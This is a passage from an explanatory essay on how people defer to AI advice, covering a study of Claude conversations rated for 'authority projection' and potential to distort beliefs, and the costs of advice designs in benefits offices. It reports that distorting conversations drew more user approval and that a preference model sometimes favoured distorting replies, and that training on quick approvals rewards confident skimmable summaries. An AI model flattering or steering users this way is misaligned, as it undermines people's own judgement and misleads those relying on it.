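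Experiments assign people a task and an adviser, whereas chatbot users choose what to ask and how much to defer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, other Claude models read the conversations and rated each relevant one for signs that it could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions.

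They also rated "authority projection", how far the user treated the AI as an authority. In mild cases, users occasionally call the AI the expert on some subject. In moderate cases, they regularly place its judgement above their own, and in severe cases they submit to it completely. In one group of conversations, users called the AI "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions about their daily routines, relationships and money.

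The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1 in 1,300 conversations* gives the rate of severe cases as 1 in 3,900, although it describes these users as merely treating the AI as an expert, which is closer to the mild level. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 26,000 severe cases daily.

Estimates of such rare events are sensitive to small errors. If the rating model wrongly labeled 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations as severe, about four in ten of the reported cases would be mistakes. In a check on a four-level scale, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but a model that accurate could still confuse moderate with severe.

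About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, compared with about 5 percent for health and less than 1 percent for software development. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the AI's words unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a milder example from Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a person sends a cover letter that Claude drafted, even though it leaves out their real reasons for applying.

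The low rates don't contradict the coin-flip trial, because the two studies measured different things. An analyst who adopts the agent's method without comment has let it decide, but nothing she typed would count as severe authority projection. Someone else may call a chatbot "Master" and then ignore its advice. Sharma and colleagues point out that deference isn't harmful in itself, since patients reasonably treat doctors as authorities. They found that conversations with more authority projection showed signs of actual harm more often, but this may be because vulnerable people are more deferential and more likely to come to harm.

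In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't determine why.

This is a problem for developers, who train their models on human preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that developers had trained to predict these preferences and to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It still sometimes favoured the reply with more potential for distortion. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar risk with AI agents. If training counts every approval as a success, tired reviewers who approve quickly will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

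Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls the constitution a crucial part of training but acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. Such documents show what developers intend, but finding out whether a model encourages independent judgement requires measuring its behaviour, and user satisfaction ratings can't replace that measurement.

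### What it costs to ask first or argue both sides

Asking for the user's view first takes time. Clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when they went first and 631 when the AI did, though the difference could be due to chance. Among those who followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds. The same gap in a benefits office would add about 26 hours for every 1,000 claims. Requiring Nevada's referees to write a reasoned decision first would add even more time, because the tool is supposed to spare them that work.

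People who commit to a view may also ignore more good advice, and some experts already ignore too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which risks counting the same evidence twice.

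Suppose deciding first makes Office A's staff keep their own verdict on 40 more of the 200 disputed claims where they now defer to the AI. If the 40 are a random selection, staff will correct about 6 more of the AI's mistakes and reject about 34 more correct recommendations. Their correct decisions will fall from 936 to about 909. But if deciding first only prompts them to act on the 20 late documents they now overlook, the total will rise to 954. A simple reminder to open new documents might achieve that in less time.

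Arguing both sides has a different drawback. An AI that makes an equally good case for approval and refusal doesn't tell staff which is probably right, and that is the most useful information it has. In the benefits offices, the two-sided arguments would have to raise staff's own accuracy from 80 to 90 percent just to match always following the AI. A better design for such claims would keep the recommendation and add the strongest evidence against it, with a link to the relevant page in the file.

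Both options were sound in the analysts' choices of method, so the agent could have withheld its preference without reducing accuracy, and a few lines on each option would have taken little time to read. An agent could reasonably argue both sides of questions like that while still giving a plain recommendation on whether a payslip exceeds the income limit. Telling the two kinds of question apart takes judgement, and a developer who leaves that judgement to the agent gives it some control over which choices people notice.

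An office can test a new form of advice by using it on a random half of its claims and planting errors in both halves. It also has to count how many correct recommendations staff reject. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a two-sided display raises the share of these that staff catch from 20 to 40 percent but also makes staff reject another 3 percent of the correct ones. In 1,000 claims, staff would catch 20 more wrong recommendations and reject 27 more correct ones.
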